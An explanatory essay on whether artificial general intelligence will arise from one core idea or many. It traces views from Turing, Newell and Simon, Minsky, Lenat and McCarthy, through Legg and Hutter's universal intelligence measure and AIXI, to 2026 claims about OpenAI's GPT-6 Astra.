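# Will artificial general intelligence come from one core idea or from many competing approaches?

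## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. People have worked towards one since the 1940s without agreeing on a definition or a test for success. They also disagree about what is still missing. Some think researchers are already pursuing the necessary ideas, and that what remains is work, money and bigger computers. Others think someone must first answer an open question, such as what intelligence is. There is a separate dispute about whether AGI will come from one or a few large ideas or from a great many small ones.

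In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, John McCarthy (2007) wrote that most AI researchers believed "new fundamental ideas are required", and concluded that nobody could predict when machines would reach human-level intelligence. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Four scholars at the University of California San Diego had already argued in *Nature* that existing language models qualify as AGI, according to a university news release by Johnson. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to years of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which are all established lines of work, rather than to a new principle.

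These statements may not conflict. McCarthy was writing ten years before the publication of the transformer, the network design used by nearly all current language models. One could reasonably call the transformer either the new fundamental idea that the majority was waiting for or good engineering within a tradition that dates from the 1950s. The majority view has also persisted. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a survey of 475 researchers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, in which 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling current approaches would produce AGI. Those respondents were judging the systems of early 2025, which were much weaker than Astra.

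### How current systems work

A neural network is a large calculation made of many small, similar steps. Each step, or unit, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The output then becomes an input to other units. The weights are the network's parameters, and large networks have hundreds of billions of them. The design descends from the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in the late 1950s. A rival tradition, in which programmers wrote the rules themselves, overshadowed neural networks for decades. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, describes a 1970s program whose creators asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Those rules left out anything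 the doctors knew but could not put into words.

Training replaces the rule-writing. The weights start at random values. A program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the wanted output, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the program moves each weight a little that way:

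new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Training repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over an enormous number of examples. Developers choose the network's layout, the data and the measure of error, but not what the finished network computes internally. Working that out is a research field of its own. Developers normally freeze the weights once training ends.

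A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to be useful. Given "The capital of France is", the network outputs a probability for each possible next word. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that example is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At 0.9 the loss falls to about 0.11. Knowing grammar and facts about France helps lower the loss, so training on enough text builds up both kinds of knowledge. This prediction stage is called pre-training, and everything after it is called post-training.

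Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, a reward scores the outcome, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Developers need a way to check answers, but they do not have to supply worked solutions. For example, a model can attempt the same mathematics problem many times while a program checks its final answers. OpenAI trains its models this way to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, says that through this training such models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

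Scaling means improving a system by giving the same method more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run it), more data and a larger network. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run until then, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. McCarthy, by contrast, thought the computers of the 1970s were fast enough if people had known how to program them.

The meaning of "scaling" has also broadened since a few years ago, when it mostly meant larger pre-training runs. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a panel of scientists, found that developers were increasingly getting improvements from post-training, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Two people who disagree about whether "scaling is enough" may therefore be using the word differently, with one meaning only larger pre-training runs and the other including the reinforcement learning that follows.

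### Three questions people run together

How many ideas does AGI need? Does the field already have them? And must anyone understand intelligence before building it? Arguments about AGI slide from one of these to another, often within a paragraph. The wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence*, which catalogues the dispute as it has run among AI safety researchers, collects at least four versions under one label:

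- progress towards AGI is lumpy, meaning that it comes in a few large advances;
- intelligence is simple, perhaps in the mathematical sense that a short program could generate it;
- people can understand its core;
- intelligence is a single technology that a team can specialise in, as a firm can specialise in cars, whereas nobody can specialise in everything that makes up a city.

The wiki tentatively suggests that if intelligence is understandable, a few large insights will produce it, but that a few large insights could produce it even if it is not understandable. Three positions that people have held show how widely the answers can differ.

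Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that most of the progress toward AGI came from one idea, which the field has had for years. In an interview for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026), he grants that a language model, like a chess program, trains on a single narrow task. But he argues that predicting the next word well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters this task can do an open-ended range of others. One objection is that language is a separate faculty in human brains, since people who lose their speech to brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. His position doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego scholars, holds that AGI is here and also says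 that "we do not understand why we were successful".

Many sceptics of scaling also look to one basic ingredient, but they think it is still missing. *Transformer* describes a group of researchers, several of whom have left large AI companies, who are convinced that evolution gave human minds something that training a transformer on text cannot recreate. Their best evidence is how little experience people need. A teenager in Florida can qualify for a driving licence after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving software has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. That gap is real, but it does not show that a single idea would close it, or that a machine has to close it in order to be general. A system that learns inefficiently might reach the same abilities with enough data.

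Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has bet that there is an undiscovered network design that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on earlier designs. In the post *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, took this as an admission that AGI needs major breakthroughs. But in the words Marcus quotes, Altman predicts only that a better design exists, which could be true even if the transformer is good enough to reach AGI.

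The position that AGI will need many ideas, none of them deep, comes from McCarthy's article, where he attributes it to "a few people". They expected to reach human-level intelligence by writing many programs of the kind programmers were already writing and by assembling vast collections of facts. On this view, the field already had its methods in 2007, and the obstacle was the amount of work. Nobody would need a theory of intelligence as a whole, but somebody would have to understand each task well enough to program it. Gradient descent removes that requirement, which is one reason the third question looks different now than it did in 2007.

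Evolution is the standard example of intelligence appearing without anyone understanding it, because it produced human intelligence by blind search. The wiki page extends the comparison to machine learning, where a similar search might find the one key principle, if there is one, before any researcher can state it. A company could then own a general machine without being able to say what makes it general. Whether the field would "have" the idea depends on whether that means being able to use it or being able to explain it.

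### The trouble with counting ideas

A core idea is a principle that can be stated briefly and from which most of a system's general ability follows. "Briefly" and "most" are imprecise, so Astra could count as one idea (train a large network, then train it more), as the three big bets OpenAI named, or as hundreds of smaller results. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports Brockman saying that an earlier pre-training run, codenamed Spud, was bringing perhaps two years of research to fruition in a single model.

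The same thing happens with proposals for replacing language models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a well-known plan for a different kind of system, which people usually refer to as one vision. Transformer splits it into two bets that could succeed or fail separately. One is on world models, internal models that a system uses to predict what its surroundings will do and what its own actions will cause. The other is on reinforcement learning. One could divide the plan further, because LeCun's way of building a world model, predicting a compressed summary of a scene instead of every pixel, is arguably a separate idea.

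The number of ideas behind a project can also change over time. Florka (2023), in *Competing Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, divides AGI projects into those that rely on a single principle and those that combine several distinct problem-solving techniques. Florka's main example is Soar, a program meant to model thinking in general. Allen Newell conceived it as a single-principle system, and it became a multiple-principle one under John Laird. Florka concludes that multiple-principle systems are more promising, but one case is weak evidence for that. Current language models also do not fit clearly into either group. Pre-training has a single objective, but developers then add reinforcement learning, and the finished models can use other software for tasks they do poorly.

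It is hard to weigh ideas by how much ability each one contributes, because their contributions interact. Brockman says that better pre-training makes all the later steps easier. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pre-trained network solves 20% of a set of problems, that reinforcement learning from a random start solves none, and that the two together solve 70%. The extra 50 points can't be credited to either idea alone. The economist Robin Hanson, on one side of the best-known version of this debate, described the disagreement as one about the "number of key insights" AGI needs, which assumes that insights can be counted.

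An approach, such as logic, neural networks or reinforcement learning, is a research programme with its own account of what general intelligence needs. Many approaches can compete even if each rests on a single idea, so counting approaches is different from counting ideas. The successful approach can also incorporate methods from its rivals. For example, a language model trained with reinforcement learning already combines two approaches.

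### Which machine was first

People can't say what the first successful AGI was built on unless they can say which machine it was. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Some months before Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared AGI achieved on a far easier definition, an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Astra meets only one or two of the ten points in Marcus's definition. Brockman did not pick a model, writing that the AGI era had begun whether one dates it to "this model, the last one, or the next one", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

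The number of ideas also depends on which machine counts as the first AGI. Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models, in which case the list needs only next-word prediction and a network able to do it well. If Astra was first, the list must also include reinforcement learning. If an AGI must be able to keep learning after its developers have finished training it, the list may still be missing an idea.

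## From Turing to McCarthy, 1947–2007

Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work in the 1930s laid the theoretical basis for general-purpose computers, may have been the first person to think seriously about making them intelligent. According to FutureLearn's *Alan Turing and imitation*, he stressed in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society that a machine should be able to learn from experience. His 1950 paper is famous for the imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. The paper ends with a less frequently quoted plan for building a machine that could pass.

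### Turing's child machine

Turing first worked out how long it would take to write the program directly. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage to play the game satisfactorily, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, the program would take a million working days, or about sixty people working steadily for fifty years without discarding any work. He thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough already and that the main problem was programming, which needed a quicker method.

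Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the starting program would be easy to write. Since nobody could expect to get it right the first time, the experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it, whereas evolution relies on random mutations.

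Part of the machine's education would consist of rewards and punishments, as in reinforcement learning. But Turing pointed out that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. So the machine would also need a way to take instructions in some language.

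Turing left several choices open. The child machine could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference built in. Researchers could start with an abstract activity such as chess, or buy the machine the best sense organs available and teach it English. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both. He expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the pupil, so on his plan somebody could produce an intelligent machine without understanding how it worked.

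Turing taught one small child machine a few things, but he considered the teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Others repeatedly proposed teaching a machine this way. In 2007 McCarthy thought the idea would eventually work, but that programs could not yet learn much of what a child learns from physical experience or understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Large language models later came closer to Turing's plan than to any other plan from this period, though the largest take up thousands of times the storage he allowed for.

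### The physical symbol system hypothesis

The researchers who founded the field a few years later mostly took a different route. In 1955 John McCarthy took the lead in writing the proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and his name for the workshop, "artificial intelligence", became the name of the field. The proposal rested on a conjecture, which the National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy* (2024) quotes, that people could in principle describe each feature of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to reproduce it. On this view, somebody has to work out what a feature of intelligence consists of before a machine can have it. McCarthy hoped that a group of smart people could make substantial progress in one summer. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he called this "very much over optimistic".

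McCarthy recalled that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came for only a few days, were the furthest ahead at the workshop. Twenty years later, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture published in 1976, they stated the assumption behind their work as a scientific hypothesis: "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

Newell and Simon defined a physical symbol system as one that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and joins them into larger structures called expressions. It also contains processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can interpret an expression if the expression stands for a process that the system can carry out. Suppose a robot stores the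 expression ON(cup, table). If the robot uses it to reach for the cup in the right place, the expression designates the cup's position. If the robot also stores PICK-UP(cup) and can run the routine named by that expression, it can interpret the expression. Newell and Simon added some stricter conditions, for example that a symbol can stand for any expression and that the system can hold a practically unlimited number of expressions.

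They used "necessary" to mean that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" to mean that people can organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. They said plainly that the hypothesis could be false.

Necessity is much easier to refute than sufficiency. A single generally intelligent system, living or artificial, that did not work by manipulating symbols would refute it. If a symbolic program fails, its defenders can always say that it was too small or badly organised, so only a long record of failure or a proof of some limit would count heavily against sufficiency. In support of their hypothesis, Newell and Simon pointed to the growing list of tasks that programs could do, and to psychological experiments in which people thought aloud while solving problems and a symbolic program reproduced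 their steps. They also argued that nobody had a specific rival theory, since behaviourism and Gestalt psychology were too vague to turn into programs, but this argument would fail as soon as somebody built a rival that worked.

Newell and Simon offered a second hypothesis to explain how symbol systems solve problems, which they thought the first did not do. On their account, stating a problem means giving a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. In chess, checkmate is an easy test for a win, but nobody has a procedure that generates only winning moves. A program therefore has to generate possible moves, look ahead, and judge the results with rough measures that are often wrong. They called this heuristic search, and thought that a system with limited time shows intelligence by trying the promising candidates early.

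In the same lecture they denied that there is any "intelligence principle", just as there is no "vital principle" that makes things alive, even though their symbol hypothesis sounds like a core idea. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, which takes one sentence to state and transformed medicine. But doctors learned from that theory only what kind of cause to look for, and finding the germ behind each disease took a great deal of separate work. The symbol hypothesis is also brief, and most of a system's ability would not follow from it.

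Newell and Simon had already tried to build a general mechanism in the 1950s. Their General Problem Solver treated every problem as turning one expression into another through a series of permitted steps. McCarthy thought they had been over-optimistic because they had an inadequate idea of what the task required. Newell's later attempt, Soar, started from a single principle but eventually used several.

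Neural networks are the obvious candidate for a counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires a symbol system. A defender can reply that a network runs on a digital computer, which is itself a symbol system, or can count almost any signal inside the network as a symbol. These replies remove most of the hypothesis's content, because Newell and Simon were making a claim about how the intelligent system itself is organised, not just about whether a computer could be intelligent. Nobody writes designating expressions into a language model, and whether training produces something that works like them is an open question. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, seems about right in concluding that evidence from neural networks and other work has weakened the hypothesis, but that nothing satisfactory has replaced it.

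### Many agents, or many facts

Marvin Minsky, who started the AI project at MIT with McCarthy, proposed that intelligence has no single underlying principle. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he described the mind as a very large collection of agents, each too simple to be intelligent. His best-known example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder only switches on three others. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End stops the work when the tower is high enough. Add in turn relies on Find, Get and Put, which rely on agents for seeing, grasping and moving the hand. Each agent has only the information it needs for its own job, so the ability to build a tower lies only in the way the agents are connected.

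The same scheme is meant to explain why a child stops playing with blocks. Another agent, Wrecker, knocks towers down. Builder and Wrecker both come under an agent for playing with blocks, which competes with agents for eating and sleeping. In Minsky's theory, an agent loses strength against its competitors while the agents below it are in conflict. If Builder and Wrecker conflict for long enough, the child leaves the blocks and goes to eat.

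The example came from a project in which Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students spent several years getting a camera, a mechanical hand and a computer to build with children's blocks. They needed hundreds of small programs to do it. But nobody built the society as a whole. The book consists of short essays, most a page long, and does not give a specification that a programmer could follow. It is also hard to say what result would count against the theory.

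A neural network also has many simple parts, but one training procedure sets them all. Minsky's agents are of many kinds, and a person or evolution has to come up with each one. The number of parts in a mind is therefore a poor guide to the number of ideas needed to make one.

Douglas Lenat relied on a large number of facts instead. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down in a logical language the common knowledge that people rarely state, such as that people stop buying things after they die. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that the project had by then taken a person-century of effort. Its staff had entered about a million axioms by hand, an average of about 40 per person per working day, covering roughly 100,000 concepts. The program had derived and stored millions more. Turing had estimated that writing an intelligent program directly would take 3,000 person-years, about 30 times the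 effort Cyc had used by 1995.

McCarthy tried Cyc on various things and said it never really worked out. One of his tests was to arrange a dinner. Cyc could state that a dinner needs a table and silverware, but it did not infer that one table is enough while every diner needs silverware. Though each fact was correct, the program still lacked something any child would know. Adding a rule about silverware would fix that case but would not reveal how many similar rules were missing. McCarthy added that his tests were some time ago and Cyc might have improved.

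Lenat had expected that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. He worked on it until his death in 2023. When he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, the project was close to 40 years old and still working on its original problem. McCarthy thought the effort worthwhile and wanted more projects like it, with different points of view. The economist Robin Hanson later defended it too. Cyc is an odd example of the "many small ideas" position, however, because its method is a single idea that can be stated in a sentence, and writing the million axioms mostly took labour rather than new ideas.

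### McCarthy's case for new fundamental ideas

McCarthy agreed with Lenat that a machine needs common sense and that logic is the way to express it. He had proposed a program of this kind in 1958. But he did not think more axioms of the same sort would be enough, and he had long been sceptical of quick routes.

In 1973 the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill published a critical survey of AI for the Science Research Council, the main funder of science in British universities. He was disappointed that programs succeeded only when people put in detailed knowledge of the subject. McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that much of the field was working on how to represent such knowledge. He had his own criticisms of the field, including that every now and then somebody invents a general scheme that is supposed to handle any problem once it has the relevant facts, and publishes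 predictions that fail. His first example was the General Problem Solver. He still expected people to keep inventing such schemes and thought that, most likely, "one of them will eventually prove adequate", but he wished the inventors would be more guarded.

By 1972 McCarthy was saying that AI needed a major stroke of genius, possibly more than one, and would take between five and five hundred years. In slides for a Stanford lecture on 23 March 2004, McCarthy (2004) asked whether more of the same would produce human-level AI, whether that meant computers a thousand times faster, more axioms of the same kind in Cyc, or bigger neural nets, and answered "No." He wrote that the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas and that his own were probably not enough. His estimate of the date was still "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

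That wide range follows from McCarthy's premise. Engineers can estimate how long a bridge will take to build because people have built bridges before, but there is no similar basis for estimating how long it will take someone to have an idea when nobody knows what the idea is. The premise does not imply that the date is far off, and McCarthy did not say it was. In *From here to human-level AI* (2007), he said he would be inclined to bet on the 21st century.

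He had two main reasons for thinking that ideas were missing. The first was that programs had only the mental mechanisms that their designers understood well enough to program. They did very well at tasks that needed only those mechanisms, but at other tasks they either failed or made up for the missing mechanisms with enormous amounts of calculation, as in chess. His favourite example of failure was Go. People divide a Go position into parts, analyse each one and then consider how they interact. Programs could not do this, and in 2007 they still played very badly.

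McCarthy's second reason concerned learning. He held that a program can learn only what it can represent, and that nearly all learning programs of the time learned to sort things into classes, such as telling letters of the alphabet apart. He did not think any of them could learn the concept of secrecy from experience. He also thought much AI research suffered from the "blank slate" view of the mind, which is close to Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a notebook. McCarthy wanted to know what newborn babies have that nobody had managed to put into a program. One of his suggestions was the expectation that the world contains solid objects that last for a while.

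Both reasons depend on the assumption, sensible in 2004, that people have to give a machine its mechanisms, or at least a way of representing things. With a large enough network and enough data, gradient descent can produce both.

### The missing abilities

McCarthy listed what a human-level system would need, whether it used logic or imitated biology. These are the main items:

- It can take in a fact that somebody tells it, for example that the screen of a laptop is mounted on glass.
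- It has common-sense knowledge of physical things, including what a dog feels and smells like, and of what happens when someone acts on them.
- It treats itself as one agent among others, who have their own likes, goals and fears.
- It revises its own concepts in the light of experience, without a person to do it.
- It tells appearance from reality, such as a solid object from the flat image that the object makes.
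- It reasons with ill-defined things. Nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, yet it is simply true that Hillary and Tenzing climbed it.
- It observes its own mental state.
- It reasons about what would have happened, as a police officer does when telling a driver that another car coming over the hill would have meant a head-on collision.

He also asked for what he called elaboration tolerance, the ability to take in new information without a redesign. His test was an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. If told that one of the missionaries can walk on water, or that there is a one-in-ten chance that the river is too rough, a person adds this to what they already know, but a programmer has to change a program written for the original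 puzzle.

McCarthy thought that the central difficulty was deciding what is relevant, and illustrated it with a physics exam. The question asks how to find the height of a building using a barometer. The intended answer is to read the air pressure at the bottom and the top, and multiply the difference by the density of mercury divided by the density of air. That ratio is about 11,000, so a difference of 4 millimetres of mercury gives a building of about 45 metres. McCarthy, in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, lists other answers that a student might offer. The student could drop the barometer from the roof and time the fall. By Galileo's law,

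height = ½ × g × t²

so if the fall takes 3 seconds, and g (the acceleration due to gravity) is 9.8 metres per second squared, the building is about 44 metres high. Or the student could compare the shadow of the barometer with the shadow of the building, lower the barometer on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height.

A machine that has to grade these answers can easily be given Galileo's law, but to use it the machine must also know that the building has a roof, that a person can get up there, and that a barometer falls when someone lets go of it. For the last answer it needs to know that janitors know about their buildings and may like presents. No one can write down in advance everything that might matter, because there is always another possible answer. McCarthy called this the common sense informatic situation. Scientists avoid it by deciding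 beforehand what to leave out of a theory. An astronomer working out the orbit of a comet may ignore the gas coming off it. Almost all AI programs also relied on a person to decide what to leave out, but McCarthy held that a human-level machine would have to decide for itself.

The student who gives the intended answer has made a guess of this kind, namely that in a physics exam only the ordinary use of a barometer counts. Ordinary logic has no room for such guesses, since adding a fact never removes a conclusion. McCarthy and others developed nonmonotonic logic, in which it can. His own version, circumscription, works roughly like this:

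bird(x) and not abnormal(x) → flies(x)

penguin(x) → abnormal(x)

The system assumes that nothing is abnormal unless the facts require it. Given that Tweety is a bird, it infers that Tweety flies. Given the further fact that Tweety is a penguin, it withdraws that conclusion without any change to its rules. McCarthy had hoped that simple rules about abnormality would also be enough for reasoning about actions. They weren't when he tried them, but he still expected a common mechanism to work.

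McCarthy's list is long, but he seems to have expected a small number of deep ideas. He doubted that an intelligent program would have a separate structure for each item. He thought a logic-based program would probably need only ordinary and nonmonotonic reasoning and a way of moving between contexts, and particular facts and definitions would cover the rest. When asked in 2007 how many areas of common sense somebody would have to formalise before there was progress towards the general case, he said 20, but added that someone who looked at even ten of them might find there were really only three.

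### Success without understanding

McCarthy expected both logic and research that imitates the brain, including neural networks, to succeed eventually, though he said the brain research would "have to take a more general approach". He described the two as runners in a race who both seemed to be walking. On one slide, he said that if logic reached human level, people would have learned how to represent the information that is available for achieving goals, but he conceded that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human level without anybody gaining that understanding.

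This is a large concession from someone who began with the Dartmouth conjecture, because it makes a theory of intelligence a separate goal rather than a necessary step.

Later events contradicted several of McCarthy's forecasts. Neural networks that evaluate whole positions made Go programs stronger than any person in the 2010s, and language models learned concepts such as secrecy from text without anyone formalising them. His "no" to bigger neural nets is harder to judge, because the networks that succeeded were much bigger but also used a design that did not exist in 2004.

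### Advice to researchers

McCarthy wanted researchers to choose problems the way geneticists chose the fruit fly *Drosophila*, which is small, cheap and useful for studying inheritance. He thought chess had once been such a problem but that competition had spoiled it, as if geneticists after 1910 had organised fruit fly races and bred flies to win them. He thought researchers needed to find out why a program missed the right move, which they could not learn from tournament scores.

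He suggested that a new graduate student formalise one small area of common sense, which he thought more useful for the moment than another general theory. One of his examples, from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, concerns two people planning a birthday present for a third, who must not find out what it is. They should not talk about the present in front of her or leave it lying around. A good solution would derive both rules from a general notion of keeping something secret, rather than list them separately.

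The slides end with a list of open problems and a remark that the work needs someone "young, smart, knowledgeable, and independent of the fashions in AI". McCarthy had seen these fashions come and go. Someone would point out that the existing approach had not reached human-level intelligence, claim that their own must therefore be better, and get some money. After a while, the new approach would not have reached it either. His example in 2007 was connectionism, the research programme built on neural networks.

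## Attempts to say what intelligence is, 2000–2019

In the 2000s a few researchers tried to develop the theory of intelligence that McCarthy had conceded might not be necessary. They thought nobody could measure progress without a precise definition.

### A score for any agent

The best-known attempt is the formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula expresses each part of that definition mathematically.

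The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter chose this set-up, which is the usual one in reinforcement learning, because a tester can't count on a machine, or a rat, to understand instructions and so has to convey the goal through rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and wins a dollar for a right guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

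The formula for an agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far;
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward;
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1;
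- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment;
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program for the environment, a quantity known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in the program needed to describe it. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. A test-taker asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

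Suppose, with invented figures, that only two environments exist. The shortest program for a simple game takes 3 bits, and the shortest program for a harder game takes 10. Their weights are 2^(−3) = 0.125 and 2^(−10), or about 0.001. A specialist that plays the hard game perfectly and earns nothing in the simple one scores

0.125 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001

A mediocre learner that earns 0.8 in the simple game and 0.1 in the hard one scores

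0.125 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.1

Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Their measure of intelligence ranks it below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards after each observation, because such a table is of some use in almost any environment.

The same arithmetic gives difficult tasks almost no weight. If the shortest program for chess takes 1,000 bits, its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. Most of what people call intelligence appears in environments at least that complex, and a slight advantage in trivial games could outweigh all of it. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length. Changing the language shifts the lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a shift of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. *A Decision Theoretic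 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without Occam's razor, there is no obvious reason to use these weights instead of others.

Legg and Hutter's definition cannot serve directly as a test because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity (K), which no program can compute in general. Legg and Veness later worked on turning it into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

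### The ideal agent

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. At each turn it does roughly the following:

1. It takes every computable environment that could have produced its history so far.
2. It weights each one by the length of its program, so that short explanations count most, and by how well that environment predicted the history.
3. For each action open to it, it works out the future reward to expect across all these environments, on the assumption that it will go on choosing well.
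4. It takes the best action, sees what happens and starts again.

In the coin game, after a long run of double heads, environments with biased coins would fit the history much better than those with fair coins, so AIXI would switch to guessing two.

AIXI is the strongest candidate for a core idea. Its definition takes a few lines of mathematics, and all of its ability follows from them. Legg and Hutter cite a proof that it comes to perform optimally in any environment where a general agent could do so. But nobody can run it, because finding the shortest program that fits some observations means trying all the shorter ones, some of which run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version that considers only programs up to a length l and a running time t. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's main exposition,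 the computation for each action still grows in proportion to t × 2^l. For programs of 300 bits, about the size of six or seven English words stored as text, 2^l is already larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

By 2007, anyone who accepted the definition had a precise answer to what intelligence is and a complete description of a perfectly intelligent system. But engineers could not learn from either how to make a real computer usefully intelligent.

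### How simple a good predictor can be

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg examined whether a short, practical program could come close to the ideal on the simplest kind of task. A predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time and guesses the next. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must itself have a complexity of about n bits or more.

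The proof takes a predictor and constructs a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of the one predicted. For example, one predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards guesses that the last symbol will repeat. The opposing sequence begins with 1. The predictor then predicts another 1, so the next symbol is 0. The result is the simple alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which this predictor gets wrong at every step.

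The same construction works against every predictor p. A program for the opposing sequence, ω, needs only a copy of p and a short instruction to run it and reverse the answer. If the instruction takes c bits, then

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence constructed so that p fails to learn it must have a complexity above n. K(p) is therefore greater than n − c.

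Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is sufficient, so the bound is close to exact. The theorem allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, so faster computers would not remove the limit. Beyond a certain complexity, mathematicians cannot prove that a given program has this predictive power.

The theorem rules out a short program that can learn every moderately complex pattern, but a general intelligence may not need to learn them all. The proof uses a sequence built to defeat one particular predictor, and patterns in the world usually aren't built that way. Simple predictors can also learn some enormously complex sequences. A short program that looks for repetition will eventually learn any repeating sequence, even if the repeated part is a million random digits long. Few would say that people lack general intelligence, yet if the brain is a kind of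 computer, the theorem applies to them too. For each person there is some sequence, hardly more complex than that person's brain, that the person could never learn.

The theorem also allows a short training method to produce a large predictor. A trained language model is a very complex predictor, and most of its complexity came from the text it was trained on rather than from the training program.

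### What the genome can hold

People are a working example of general intelligence, and the size of the human genome limits how much information is needed to start one. The genome has roughly 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the total is about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Much of that is repetitive, and a good deal of the rest concerns organs other than the brain. A child who begins with this information and has a reasonable upbringing becomes intelligent. By this argument, the learning method people are born with cannot be more complex than the genome, and is probably much simpler.

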